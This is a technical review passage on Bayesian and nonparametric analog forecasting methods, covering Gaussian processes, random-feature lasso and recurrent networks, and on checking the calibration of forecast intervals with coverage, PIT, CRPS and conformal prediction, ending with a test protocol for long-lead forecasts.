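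$$k(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}') = v\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}'\rVert^2}{2\theta_1}\right).$$

Here $v$ is the variance of $f$ at any state before the forecaster has seen data. Let $\mathbf{K}$ hold the covariances between library states, $\mathbf{k}_*$ those between the target and each library state, and $\mathbf{y}$ the successors. The predictive distribution, which Wan and Sapsis (2016), in *Reduced-space Gaussian Process Regression for Data-Driven Probabilistic Forecast of Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, use to forecast simulated chaotic systems, is normal with

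$$\text{mean} = \mathbf{k}_*'(\mathbf{K}+\sigma^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \text{variance} = v + \sigma^2 - \mathbf{k}_*'(\mathbf{K}+\sigma^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}_* .$$

If $\mathbf{w} = (\mathbf{K}+\sigma^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*$, the mean is $\sum_i w_i\,y_{i+\tau}$, a weighted sum of past successors, as in any analog forecast. But these weights also depend on how similar the library states are to each other. Two near-copies of the same state share their weight instead of each counting in full. The weights can be negative and need not sum to 1.

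In the three-analog example, the target is at 0, the analogs are at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the successors are 1.0, 1.4 and −0.6. With $v=1$, $\theta_1=0.05$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$, the weights are 0.62, −0.07 and −0.10. The forecast is 0.58, lower than the 1.03 from kernel weights, because these weights sum to only 0.45 and the remaining 0.55 is on the prior mean of zero. The standard deviation is 0.93.

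Adding 0.5 to each squared distance from the target left the Bayesian analog model's interval unchanged. Here it multiplies every entry of $\mathbf{k}_*$ by $r = e^{-5}$, or about 0.007, and no normalisation cancels this factor. The mean is multiplied by $r$, which brings it almost to zero, and the last term of the variance is multiplied by $r^2$. The standard deviation rises to 1.12, its ceiling of $\sqrt{v+\sigma^2}$. A stationary kernel depends only on the difference between two states. With any such kernel that falls to zero with distance, the forecast far from the library returns to the long-term average and its variance to the prior level.

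### Switching off useless lags

Ten irrelevant coordinates can ruin a Euclidean search for analogs. A Gaussian process can give each lag its own sensitivity $\phi_i$ instead of sharing one bandwidth:

$$k(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}') = v\,\exp\!\left(-\sum_i \phi_i\,(x_i-x_i')^2\right).$$

A large $\phi_i$ means a short length scale, so $f$ can change quickly along that lag. If $\phi_i=0$, the lag has no effect on the covariance and drops out of the model. The covariance uses the weighted distance of Fraedrich and Rückert, but the weights come from a prior and the probability of the record.

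According to GPEDM's *Mathematical foundation*, the prior for each $\phi_i$ peaks at zero, so a lag without a strong influence tends to drop out of the model. The prior's mean corresponds to a function that has, on average, one peak or trough along that lag, which discourages very wiggly functions. The software first scales all the data to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 so that the same prior suits every variable.

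The record adds its own pressure towards simplicity. For $N$ library states, the log-probability of the successors is

$$-\tfrac12\,\mathbf{y}'(\mathbf{K}+\sigma^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y} \;-\; \tfrac12\log\lvert\mathbf{K}+\sigma^2\mathbf{I}\rvert \;-\; \tfrac{N}{2}\log 2\pi .$$

The first term rewards a good fit, and the second penalises kernels flexible enough to fit almost anything. If $f$ is flat along some lag, a small $\phi_i$ reduces the penalty without worsening the fit. Unlike the leave-one-out product in the Bayesian analog model, this is a proper joint probability for the whole record, so two similar years do not count twice.

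The fitted values reflect the shape of each lag's effect as well as its importance. *Automatic Dynamic Relevance Determination for Gaussian process regression with high-dimensional functional inputs* (2022) warns that a length scale also depends on whether the response is linear. A lag with a strong linear effect can have a smaller $\phi_i$ than one with a weak but wavy effect. That paper lets relevance follow a parametric curve across the inputs instead of estimating each value separately. A similar curve over the lags might suit short records, since 24 separate sensitivities are a lot to estimate from 94 years of data.

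Another remedy is to pool records. *GPEDM package* describes its models as hierarchical, and *Assessing direct effects of insect change on insectivore populations* uses this structure to share information between British monitoring sites. The embedding vectors in that study use lags of at most three years.

### What the kernel and the noise term assume

The Gaussian process's variance formula doesn't include the analogs' successors, so for fixed settings the interval is equally wide whether three analogs have identical successors or very different ones. The interval widens when the matches are distant, whereas the spread of the analogs widens it when their successors differ, and a forecaster would like an interval that reflects both.

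The model's noise is normal and has the same variance everywhere. For the tide gauge that reads 1, the model would predict a bell curve centred on 1, although the next reading is always 2 or 0. The model also treats the lagged values as exact, although they contain as much measurement error as the value to be forecast.

The rate at which uncertainty grows depends on the length scale, which the forecaster estimates where there are data and applies where there are none. Suppose the library has noise-free states at −0.5 and 0.5 and nothing between them, and $v=1$. At 0, the standard deviation of $f$ is 0.17 if the length scale $\sqrt{\theta_1}$ is 1, and 0.94 if it is 0.3. If the system behaves smoothly on both sides of the gap but has a threshold inside it, 0.17 is far too low. This matters for fisheries, where managers may have no data from the region in which a stock would collapse. *Avoiding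 tipping points in fisheries management through Gaussian process dynamic programming* uses a Gaussian process to represent uncertainty where data are missing, but the result depends on the assumed kernel.

A fully Bayesian forecast would also average over $v$, $\theta_1$ and $\sigma^2$. Wan and Sapsis note that this usually takes too much computation, so they use the single best-fitting values, and the interval therefore leaves out uncertainty about these settings. Fitting still requires inverting an $N$-by-$N$ matrix, which takes a number of operations proportional to $N^3$. This is trivial for 94 years, and Wan and Sapsis consider it feasible for more than ten thousand states.

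Buckner, Meunier and colleagues (2024), in *Recovering complex ecological dynamics from time series using state-space universal dynamic equations*, compared a Gaussian process on delay vectors with a neural network that models measurement error separately. On 25 simulated food chains, the network forecast better over ten years except when measurement errors were small and random disturbances were large. This fits the weakness described above, because treating the lags as exact is reasonable only when measurements are good. They also tested both methods on two Pacific fisheries, alongside linear and random-walk models but no analog forecast. A network that included a standard equation for population growth gave the best one-year forecasts.

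### Random features and a Bayesian lasso

Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *rfBLT*, replace the Gaussian process with an ordinary regression on many random curves. The name stands for "random feature Bayesian lasso Takens". For a series with one value a day, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the change from each day to the next, and smooth the changes with a seven-day moving average.
2. Build embedding vectors from the last nine daily values, or the last 20 for share prices.
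3. Draw random weights $\mathbf{w}_j$ and shifts $b_j$ once, and turn each vector $\mathbf{x}$ into $D$ features, $z_j(\mathbf{x}) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(\mathbf{w}_j'\mathbf{x}+b_j)$. Nguyen and Ho set $D$ to about half the number of training points.
4. Regress the smoothed change on the features, using a prior that pulls most coefficients close to zero but lets a few stay large. This is the Bayesian lasso.
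5. Draw coefficients and an error variance from the posterior. Predict tomorrow's smoothed change, then add one random error for the regression and another for the smoothing.
6. Add the result to today's value, put the new value into the embedding vector, and repeat for seven days.
7. Do this for every posterior draw. The average is the forecast, and the middle 95% of the simulated values for each day is the credible interval.

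The cosines are a substitute for a kernel that takes less computation. If the random weights are normal, the sum $\sum_j z_j(\mathbf{x})\,z_j(\mathbf{x}')$ approaches a Gaussian kernel as $D$ grows. If the coefficients had equal normal priors, the regression would approximate a Gaussian process. Posterior draws can differ more where the record constrains them less, so the intervals can widen for unusual targets. However, the two error variances are the same everywhere, and the method does not average over the embedding length, the smoothing or the random features.

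Nguyen and Ho tested seven-day forecasts on 100 noisy simulations of an epidemic and on three real series: new COVID-19 cases and deaths in Canada's second wave, and the S&P 500 share index. They compared their model with ARIMA, Holt's method (which extends the recent trend), a random forest, a recurrent neural network and a second version of their own model, but not with an analog forecast or a Gaussian process.

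On the simulations, rfBLT was best while the epidemic was rising, with a median relative error of 0.17 compared with 0.30 for Holt's method and 0.33 for ARIMA. Near the peak, all three methods kept predicting growth, and the recurrent network had a smaller error than rfBLT. On the real data, rfBLT had the lowest median error only for COVID-19 cases, although Nguyen and Ho conclude that it outperforms all the other methods. ARIMA was best for deaths, and ARIMA and Holt's method were best for the share index.

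Their evidence for the model on the share index is that it correctly predicted whether the index would be above or below its starting value 50–60% of the time, compared with 3–5% for ARIMA. But random guessing would have scored about 50%, and ARIMA's forecasts were flat, which the score counts as wrong unless the index is exactly unchanged.

The next table shows how often the outcome fell inside the 95% intervals. Each cell gives rfBLT first, then ARIMA.

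| Series | One day ahead | Seven days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases | 91% / 91% | 79% / 73% |
| COVID-19 deaths | 82% / 82% | 79% / 81% |
| S&P 500 | 77% / 80% | 87% / 77% |

All of these are below 95%. A week ahead, rfBLT's intervals contained more outcomes than ARIMA's for both cases and the share index, but they were narrower for cases and 27% wider for the share index. The percentages are rough, because the forecasts overlap. The 86 share-index forecasts span only 92 trading days, enough for 13 non-overlapping seven-day forecasts.

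One likely cause of the low coverage is treating each day's smoothing error as independent. When a trend turns, a moving average lags behind it and errs in the same direction for several days. If each error has a standard deviation of 1, the sum of seven errors has a standard deviation of 2.6 when they are independent and 7 when they are identical. Near the simulated peak, coverage fell from about 90% on the first day to 40% on the seventh.

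The second version of the model uses the same embedding vectors as the first and differs only in predicting the next value directly instead of the smoothed change. Its larger errors on the real data are therefore evidence for smoothing, not for embedding, even though this version was meant to show the value of Takens' theorem by leaving it out.

### A separate function for each lag

Normal noise cannot represent a future with two distinct possibilities. Heiner and Kottas (2020), in *Autoregressive Density Modeling with the Gaussian Process Mixture Transition Distribution*, allow for this by giving each lag its own Gaussian process and its own probability $\lambda_\ell$:

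$$p(y_t \mid \text{past}) = \lambda_0\,N(\mu_0,\sigma_0^2) + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\lambda_\ell\,N\big(\mu_\ell+f_\ell(y_{t-\ell}),\,\sigma_\ell^2\big).$$

The next value comes from one of these distributions, chosen at random with probabilities $\lambda_\ell$. The first ignores the past, and each of the others depends on a single lag. A prior pushes most of the probabilities towards zero, which selects the useful lags.

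On 299 waiting times between eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, the model gave a weight of 0.57 to the previous wait and 0.43 to a distribution that does not depend on past waits. This combination reproduced the two peaks in the distribution of the next wait after a long one. In 30 years of Alaskan pink salmon counts, the count from two years earlier received a weight of 0.975, as expected for a fish with a two-year life cycle.

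The model is poorly suited to embedding vectors because it conditions on one lag at a time. If the tide reads 1 now and read 0 one step earlier, the next reading must be 2. But a reading of 1 alone can be followed by 2 or 0 one step later, and a reading of 0 alone by 2 or −2 two steps later. With equal weights on the two lags, the mixture gives 2 a probability of only one half.

Heiner and Kottas found the same problem in a simulated predator–prey system whose next value depends on exactly two lags. With 105 values, the model used only one lag and treated the rest as noise, although the system has no noise. They advise against using the model for such systems unless it includes functions of several lags. In another simulation, they suggest that the stationary kernel may have made the model's intervals too narrow across a gap in the data. They did not compare the model with analog forecasts.

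### Analogs inside a population model

Lagergren, Reeder and colleagues, in *Forecasting and uncertainty quantification using a hybrid of mechanistic and non-mechanistic models*, did make that comparison. Their data were 21 series of flour beetle counts, taken every two weeks, with 20% noise added. A known model has one equation each for larvae, pupae and adults. The adult equation is

$$A_t = P_{t-1}\,e^{-cA_{t-1}} + (1-\mu)A_{t-1},$$

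where the first term counts the pupae that escape being eaten by adults, and the second counts the surviving adults. The hybrid keeps some of the equations and replaces the other variables with nearest-neighbour forecasts. To forecast adults, for example, it draws the unknown starting number from its posterior, draws one neighbour's whole pupae trajectory with probability equal to its weight, and runs the equation forward. Many such runs give an interval that covers both kinds of uncertainty.

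For each life stage, at least one hybrid beat both the full model and the plain nearest-neighbour forecast for the first two or three steps (four to six weeks). After that it did about as well as the full model. The hybrids probably did better because they have fewer unknowns to estimate. The full model has seven, and the hybrid with only the adult equation has one.

However, the best of the six hybrids differed between life stages, so choosing it after seeing the results exaggerates the advantage. In the one series that Lagergren and colleagues show, the hybrid's credible intervals were narrower than the full model's. They don't report the intervals' coverage, and the method treats the substituted counts as exact during training despite the added noise, so the hybrid's intervals may be too narrow.

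*Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?* argues that simple Bayesian checks can show when a parametric model is likely to forecast badly, which would be another benefit of keeping an equation.

### A Bayesian recurrent network

McDermott and Wikle (2019), in *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Network Models for Forecasting and Quantifying Uncertainty*, went on to replace analogs with a network that has a memory. At each time, 20 hidden units combine their own previous values with the current embedding vector:

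$$\mathbf{h}_t = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\delta}{|\lambda_W|}\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}_{t-1} + \mathbf{U}\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_t\right).$$

The forecast is a linear combination of the hidden units and their squares, plus normal noise with constant variance. Dividing by $|\lambda_W|$, the size of the largest eigenvalue of $\mathbf{W}$, and keeping $\delta$ between 0 and 1 helps keep the memory stable. $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{U}$ are random in the echo state networks mentioned earlier, but here they have priors that push most entries close to zero, and the model averages over their posterior.

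The embedding is handled in a less Bayesian way than in the analog model, because McDermott and Wikle choose its length and lag by cross-validation with an echo state network and then hold them fixed. For unemployment in 12 American states, cross-validation selected no past values.

They tested the network on the large-scale variables of a noisy Lorenz-96 system, three steps ahead. Its 95% intervals contained 91.9% of the outcomes, compared with 72.8% for an ensemble of echo state networks. They also forecast Pacific temperatures six months ahead during the El Niño of 2015–16. In the region that forecasters use to track El Niño, the squared error was 0.223, compared with 0.319 for the echo state ensemble and 0.785 for a linear model. The mean forecast was too low at the peak, but the intervals included a large warming. This is one event, so it is weak evidence of how the network would do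 in other years.

McDermott and Wikle cite their analog model but do not include it in the comparison. The network's intervals are not necessarily wider for unfamiliar states. Its hidden units stay between −1 and 1, so beyond a certain point a more extreme input hardly changes the forecast or its interval.

### The methods compared

In the table, a direct forecast predicts the value at the chosen lead time straight from the present, while a recursive forecast predicts one step ahead and feeds the result back in to predict the next.

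| Method | Treated as uncertain | Wider intervals when matches are poor? | Forecasts several steps ahead | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian analog model | Number of neighbours, embedding length, bandwidth, error variance | Only if different settings give different forecasts | Direct | Low; 5,000 sampling rounds per district in Iowa |
| Gaussian process | The function; often not the kernel settings | Yes, up to a ceiling | Direct or recursive | About $N^3$ operations to fit |
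| rfBLT | Regression coefficients, their shrinkage and the regression's error variance | Possibly, through the coefficients | Recursive, with simulated errors | Moderate; regression on about $N/2$ features |
| Gaussian-process mixture | Functions, lag probabilities, kernel settings and noise | Yes, but perhaps too little in gaps | Recursive, by simulation | High; simulating ahead can cost as much as fitting |
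| Beetle hybrid | Equation parameters and choice of neighbour | Only if the neighbours' paths differ | Neighbours' paths drive the equations step by step | Moderate; 40,000 rounds of a small model |
| Bayesian recurrent network | Network weights and error variance; not the embedding | Not reliably | Direct | High; 100,000 rounds |

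## Checking whether the intervals are right

A 95% credible interval is a statement within a model, so it may contain the real outcome more or less than 95% of the time. Deliu and Liseo (2025), in *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*, set the two statements side by side. The Bayesian statement takes the data as given and the model as true:

$$P(y_{\text{new}} \in C \mid \text{data, model}) = 0.95 .$$

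The long-run statement averages over repeated records and outcomes from whatever process actually produces them:

$$P\big(Y_{\text{new}} \in C(Y_1,\dots,Y_n)\big) \ge 0.95 .$$

The Bayesian statement holds by construction even when the long-run statement is badly wrong, so only comparing the intervals with outcomes can reveal the error. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (Fong and Holmes, 2021) gives an example with records of 442 diabetes patients. The 80% credible intervals contained 80.6% of new patients' values with a reasonable prior on the noise, but 56.3% with a prior that made the noise too small.

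### Measuring calibration and sharpness

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. For $T$ forecasts with lower limits $l_t$ and upper limits $u_t$,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{l_t \le y_t \le u_t\},$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition is true and 0 if not. Four outcomes inside out of five give 80%.

Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. A simple measure is the average interval width, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (u_t - l_t)$. An interval from −1 to 1 degrees is half as wide as one from −2 to 2, so it is sharper. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery recommend the sharpest forecasts that are calibrated, meaning consistent with the outcomes (*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, 2007).

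The probability integral transform (PIT) checks the whole distribution instead of one interval. It is the probability that the forecast gave to values no higher than the outcome:

$$p_t = F_t(y_t).$$

The probability integral transform (PIT) is the probability the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome. If the forecast is normal with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, an outcome of 1.5 has a PIT of 0.84. With 4,500 posterior draws, the PIT is the share of draws at or below the outcome. Calibrated forecasts of a continuous quantity have PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A U-shaped histogram of PIT values usually means the forecast distributions are too narrow, a hump-shaped one means they are too wide, and a sloped one means they are biased.

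The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) combines calibration and sharpness in one number, in the units of the forecast quantity:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{z \ge y\}\big)^2\,dz = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'| .$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast, and lower scores are better. In the lake example, the two equally likely successors were −0.3 and 1.4. If either value occurs, the average distance from a draw to the outcome is 0.85, and so is the average distance between two draws. The score is therefore 0.425. For a point forecast, the CRPS is the absolute error, so forecasting only the mean, 0.55, would score 0.85.

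The CRPS penalises both overconfidence and vagueness. If the outcome is 1 degree from the mean of a normal forecast, standard deviations of 0.2, 1 and 4 degrees give scores of 0.89, 0.60 and 1.03. A forecaster who issues only intervals can use the interval score, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005) recommend in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. For a 95% interval, the score is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. An interval from 0 to 4 scores 4 if it contains the outcome, and 8 if the outcome is 4.1.

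Coverage and the PIT can both look perfect for poor forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean that changed every time. The ideal forecaster knew each mean. The climatological forecaster always gave the long-run distribution. The unfocused forecaster mixed the correct distribution with a copy shifted up or down at random. Hamill's forecaster picked at random from three distributions, one too high, one too low and one too wide. All four had nearly flat PIT histograms.

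| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

The climatological forecaster's 90% interval runs from −2.33 to 2.33. It contains the outcome 98% of the time when the true mean is 0, but only 63% of the time when the true mean is 2. These errors cancel in the average, so the overall coverage is excellent, but the interval would be unreliable for someone who needs the forecast mainly in extreme years.

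### Seven years and four thousand grid points

Suppose that a forecaster tests 95% intervals on seven independent years, as many as in the Iowa test, and all seven outcomes fall inside. If the true coverage is $c$, this happens with probability $c^7$. The exact two-sided 95% bound is the value of $c$ at which that probability is 2.5%:

$$c = 0.025^{1/7} = 0.59 .$$

After seven years without a miss, the true coverage of the intervals could still be as low as 59%. Intervals that cover only 80% of outcomes would have no misses in seven years about one time in five. Correct 95% intervals would have at least one miss about 30% of the time, but two or more only 4% of the time, so two misses are some evidence against the intervals. To raise the lower bound on coverage to 90%, the forecaster would need 36 years without a miss.

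A map with thousands of grid points seems to offer many more tests, but one wet spring can push most of them above their intervals together. If every pair of points has a correlation of $\rho$ between their hits and misses, $n$ points carry as much information about average coverage as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 4,000 points and $\rho = 0.3$, that is 3.3. Adding more points can never raise it above $1/\rho$.

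In the extreme case, every point falls inside its interval in 19 years out of 20, and none does in the remaining year. The intervals then have the correct 95% coverage at every point, but a single year's map shows coverage of either 100% or 0%. The single-year waterfowl maps have the same limitation. Gneiting and colleagues warn that such dependence often hinders formal tests, particularly when analysts pool PIT values over space.

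Overlapping lead times create similar dependence. If a forecaster issues a six-month forecast every month, consecutive forecasts share five months of unknown weather. The PIT values of forecasts issued up to five months apart can then be related even if the forecasts are ideal, so 60 monthly forecasts are not 60 independent tests.

### How a test can flatter a forecast

Leakage occurs when information about a test outcome gets into the forecast. It often comes from neighbouring times. The average for January to March shares two of its three months with the average for February to April, so a library that contains one also contains much of the information in the other. Simon and colleagues did not prevent this kind of leakage in their solar-wind test, because the only data they excluded from the library was the stretch being matched.

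A real forecast can use only library states whose successors are already known. A test that also uses later years needs a gap on both sides of the target, long enough to remove shared observations and most short-term persistence. Long-term averages, EOFs and trends can also leak information from the test years if the analyst computes them before setting those years aside. Leakage makes the test errors too small, so intervals that are too narrow for real use can pass.

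Tuning on the test years has the same effect. Suppose ten versions of a model all have 95% intervals that actually contain the outcome only 80% of the time. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one version's intervals contain all seven outcomes is about 90%. Reporting only that version would hide the fact that the intervals are too narrow.

Climate drift can make intervals that used to be right inaccurate. If the average rises by one standard deviation and the forecaster does not adjust, the coverage of a 95% interval falls to 83%. Calculating coverage separately for the early and late years can show a drop that an average over the whole test may hide.

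Intervals can also be too wide in ordinary states and too narrow in unusual ones. Fong and Holmes simulated five groups with different amounts of noise and fitted a model that assumed the same noise in all of them. Its 80% intervals covered 83% of outcomes overall, but 52% in the noisiest group and 100% in the quietest. The Bayesian analog model could have this problem because it assumes the same error variance in every year. Given enough years, comparing coverage in years with close analogs and years with distant ones would test for this directly.

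### Forecasting the solar wind from past errors

da Silva, Parlikar and colleagues (2026), in *Post-processing Probabilistic Forecasts of the Solar Wind by Data Mining Similar Scenarios*, put calibration at the centre of an analog method. They started with ADAPT-WSA, a model that predicts the wind's speed at Earth from maps of the Sun's magnetic field, and used analogs to estimate its error one to seven days ahead:

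1. Describe the present scenario by the last 12 hours of observed speeds, the last 12 hours of predicted speeds, and the predictions from now to the target time.
2. Find the 275 most similar scenarios among about 16,000 from 2010 to 2020, and weight each by $1/d^2$.
3. Look up the model's error in each of those scenarios and add it to the present prediction.
4. Fit a skew normal distribution, a bell curve that can have one tail longer than the other, to the 275 results.

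Including the recent predictions shows whether the model has been doing well lately. Including the upcoming ones helps because some events are harder to forecast than others. In an example from May 2010, the interval widened as a fast stream caught up with slower wind, then narrowed once the model and the observations agreed.

The table shows how many observations fell inside the 25%, 50% and 75% intervals. The last two columns give the average gap between stated and actual coverage over all levels, in percentage points. The fixed-width baseline is a normal distribution centred on the model's prediction, with the model's overall root-mean-square error as its standard deviation.

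| Days ahead | 25% interval | 50% interval | 75% interval | Gap, analogs | Gap, fixed width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.3% | 50.6% | 75.1% | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 25.8% | 50.3% | 74.3% | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| 7 | 25.6% | 50.0% | 72.8% | 1.0 | 4.7 |

The mean of the new distribution was also a better point forecast than the original prediction. Three days ahead, its root-mean-square error was 87 kilometres a second, compared with 103 for the original. A forecast that repeated the speed from one solar rotation earlier, about 27 days, had an error of 95.

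The agreement in coverage is excellent, but the test design makes it easier to achieve. Da Silva and colleagues excluded scenarios within one solar rotation of the target, a sensible precaution against leakage, but otherwise let each test draw on all 11 years, including years after the target. The library errors and the test errors therefore have almost the same overall distribution, so even a method that ignored the scenario and used all the errors equally would have nearly perfect average coverage.

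The number of neighbours and the 12-hour window were also chosen from 420 combinations to minimise the calibration gap on the same data. With thousands of forecasts and only two settings, this probably matters less than it would in a seven-year test. Still, fitting the method on 2010–2017 and testing it on 2018–2020 would be more convincing. The study reports neither the CRPS nor the coverage in different kinds of scenario, so it does not show how much varying the interval width improves the forecasts.

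### Conformal prediction

If past intervals were too narrow, a forecaster can widen the next one by an amount that depends on past errors. Conformal prediction does this with a guarantee that does not require the model to be right. The common "split" version works as follows:

1. Fit the forecasting method on one part of the record.
2. Forecast $n$ other cases, and compute a score for each, such as $r_i = |y_i-\hat{y}_i|/s_i$, where $s_i$ is the predicted standard deviation.
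3. For coverage of $1-\alpha$, sort the scores and let $q$ be the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, rounding up to a whole number.
4. Issue the interval $\hat{y} \pm q\,s$ for the new case.

With 39 past errors and a target of 95%, $q$ is the 38th smallest score. If $q$ is 2.6, the interval is about a third wider than the usual ±1.96 standard deviations, and if $q$ is 1.5, it is narrower.

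The guarantee requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores. With 19 past errors, $q$ is the largest of them, and the new score exceeds it with probability at most one in 20. With fewer than 19, the position in step 3 is past the end of the list, so the 95% interval is infinite.

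The 95% is an average over possible sets of past errors as well as new outcomes. A forecaster with 19 independent errors has a 14% chance of getting an interval whose true coverage is below 90%. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to each kind of state. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the guarantee does not directly imply calibrated PIT values.

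Fong and Holmes used the predictive density of a Bayesian model as the score. In the diabetes example with the bad prior, this raised coverage from 56.3% to 80.9% by widening the average interval from 1.14 to 1.87. In the simulation with five groups, they ranked scores within each group. The average interval widened from 3.61 to 7.27 in the noisiest group and narrowed from 3.57 to 1.23 in the quietest, and coverage in both came close to 80%. For 95% intervals, ranking within groups would need at least 19 past cases per group, and few long-lead records would have that many strong El Niños.

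### When errors depend on each other

Successive forecast errors are rarely exchangeable, because a dry year may follow another dry year and the climate may drift. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, explain why split conformal prediction often works anyway. They measure how much the distribution of a record changes when blocks of it are swapped, and use this to bound the loss of coverage. In their simulations, the loss grew roughly in proportion to $t/n$, where $t$ is how long the dependence lasts and $n$ is the number of past errors. Their theory confirms this rate for a broad class of records whose statistics stay the same over time, so it is more reassuring when dry years cluster than when the climate is warming.

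Even if average coverage is right, a particular test may differ from it. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, derive the approximate standard error of the coverage in a test of $m$ forecasts:

$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}} .$$

For independent errors, $\sigma^2 = \alpha(1-\alpha)$. If 90% intervals cover only 85% of outcomes, with 200 past errors and 200 test forecasts, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the 5-point shortfall could be chance. Positive dependence between hits increases $\sigma$, which makes the shortfall even weaker evidence that the intervals are wrong. Zhai and colleagues estimate $\sigma$ by dividing the past errors into blocks and measuring how much coverage varies between blocks.

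When a record is very persistent, deviations in coverage shrink more slowly as the number of forecasts grows. In one model from Zhai and colleagues, correlations fade in inverse proportion to only the 0.2 power of the time between observations, and halving the typical deviation takes 32 times as many forecasts instead of four. The deviations also no longer follow a normal distribution, so Zhai and colleagues estimate their distribution by repeating the calibration and test within blocks of the past record.

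*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) sorts the newer methods into those that reweight past errors, those that keep updating the error distribution, and those that adjust the target coverage as outcomes arrive. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) also covers methods that treat whole trajectories as exchangeable units, which suits collections of many separate series.

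These methods need more past errors than an annual forecast usually provides. If an error's weight halves every ten years, the usual weighted rule assigns at least 6.7% of the total weight to the unknown new error. Because this exceeds 5%, the 95% interval is infinite however long the record is.

Adaptive methods have a similar problem. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a simple rule in 2021:

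$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t),$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which widens the next interval. With a 95% target, it takes 19 hits to offset one miss, whatever the value of $\gamma$. That is less than a day for hourly forecasts, but 19 years for a forecast issued every November. With $\gamma = 0.05$, a single miss would lower $\alpha_t$ from 0.05 to 0.0025, and a finite interval would then require 399 past errors.

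### A test protocol for a long-lead forecast

For an annual analog forecast several months ahead, a credible test could run as follows:

1. **Fix the choices first.** Write down the quantity, region, lead time, interval levels and scores before looking at the test results. Choose one main version of the model.
2. **Forecast forward through the record.** For each test year, recompute the averages, trend, patterns, model settings and library from data available at the time. With a record from 1915 to 2008, starting in 1965 gives 44 forecasts instead of seven.
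3. **Save whole distributions.** Keep the posterior predictive draws for regional averages as well as single locations, since intervals can be right for one and wrong for the other.
4. **Issue a climatological interval for the same years.** Use past values from the same time of year, and treat the trend in the same way as for the analogs. With 39 past Mays, their full range serves as a 95% interval. Gneiting and Raftery note that climatological forecasts are calibrated by construction but often not sharp, so matching their coverage is not enough.
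5. **Count years, not grid points.** Report coverage at 50%, 80% and 95%, with exact bounds for the regional average. If 42 of 44 outcomes fall inside their 95% intervals, true coverage is probably between 85% and 99%. Those bounds assume independent years and should be wider if misses cluster.
6. **Plot the PIT values.** *Forecasting* (2020) warns that small test sets require care in choosing the number of bins. Four or five are plenty for 44 years.
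7. **Compare scores year by year.** Report the average width, the interval score and the CRPS, along with $1-\text{CRPS}_{\text{analog}}/\text{CRPS}_{\text{climatology}}$. Estimate the uncertainty of the difference by resampling whole years, or blocks of years if the errors persist.
8. **Look for hidden failures.** Compare early years with late ones, and years with close analogs with years without them. Give the number of years in each group, because some groups will be too small to judge.
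9. **Correct only with earlier errors.** Once at least 19 genuine forecast errors are available, try a conformal correction on later years and publish the scores with and without it.
10. **Freeze the method and publish new forecasts in advance.** Researchers who developed the model already know what happened in the old years. If the analogs do not beat climatology on the CRPS, issue the climatological interval.
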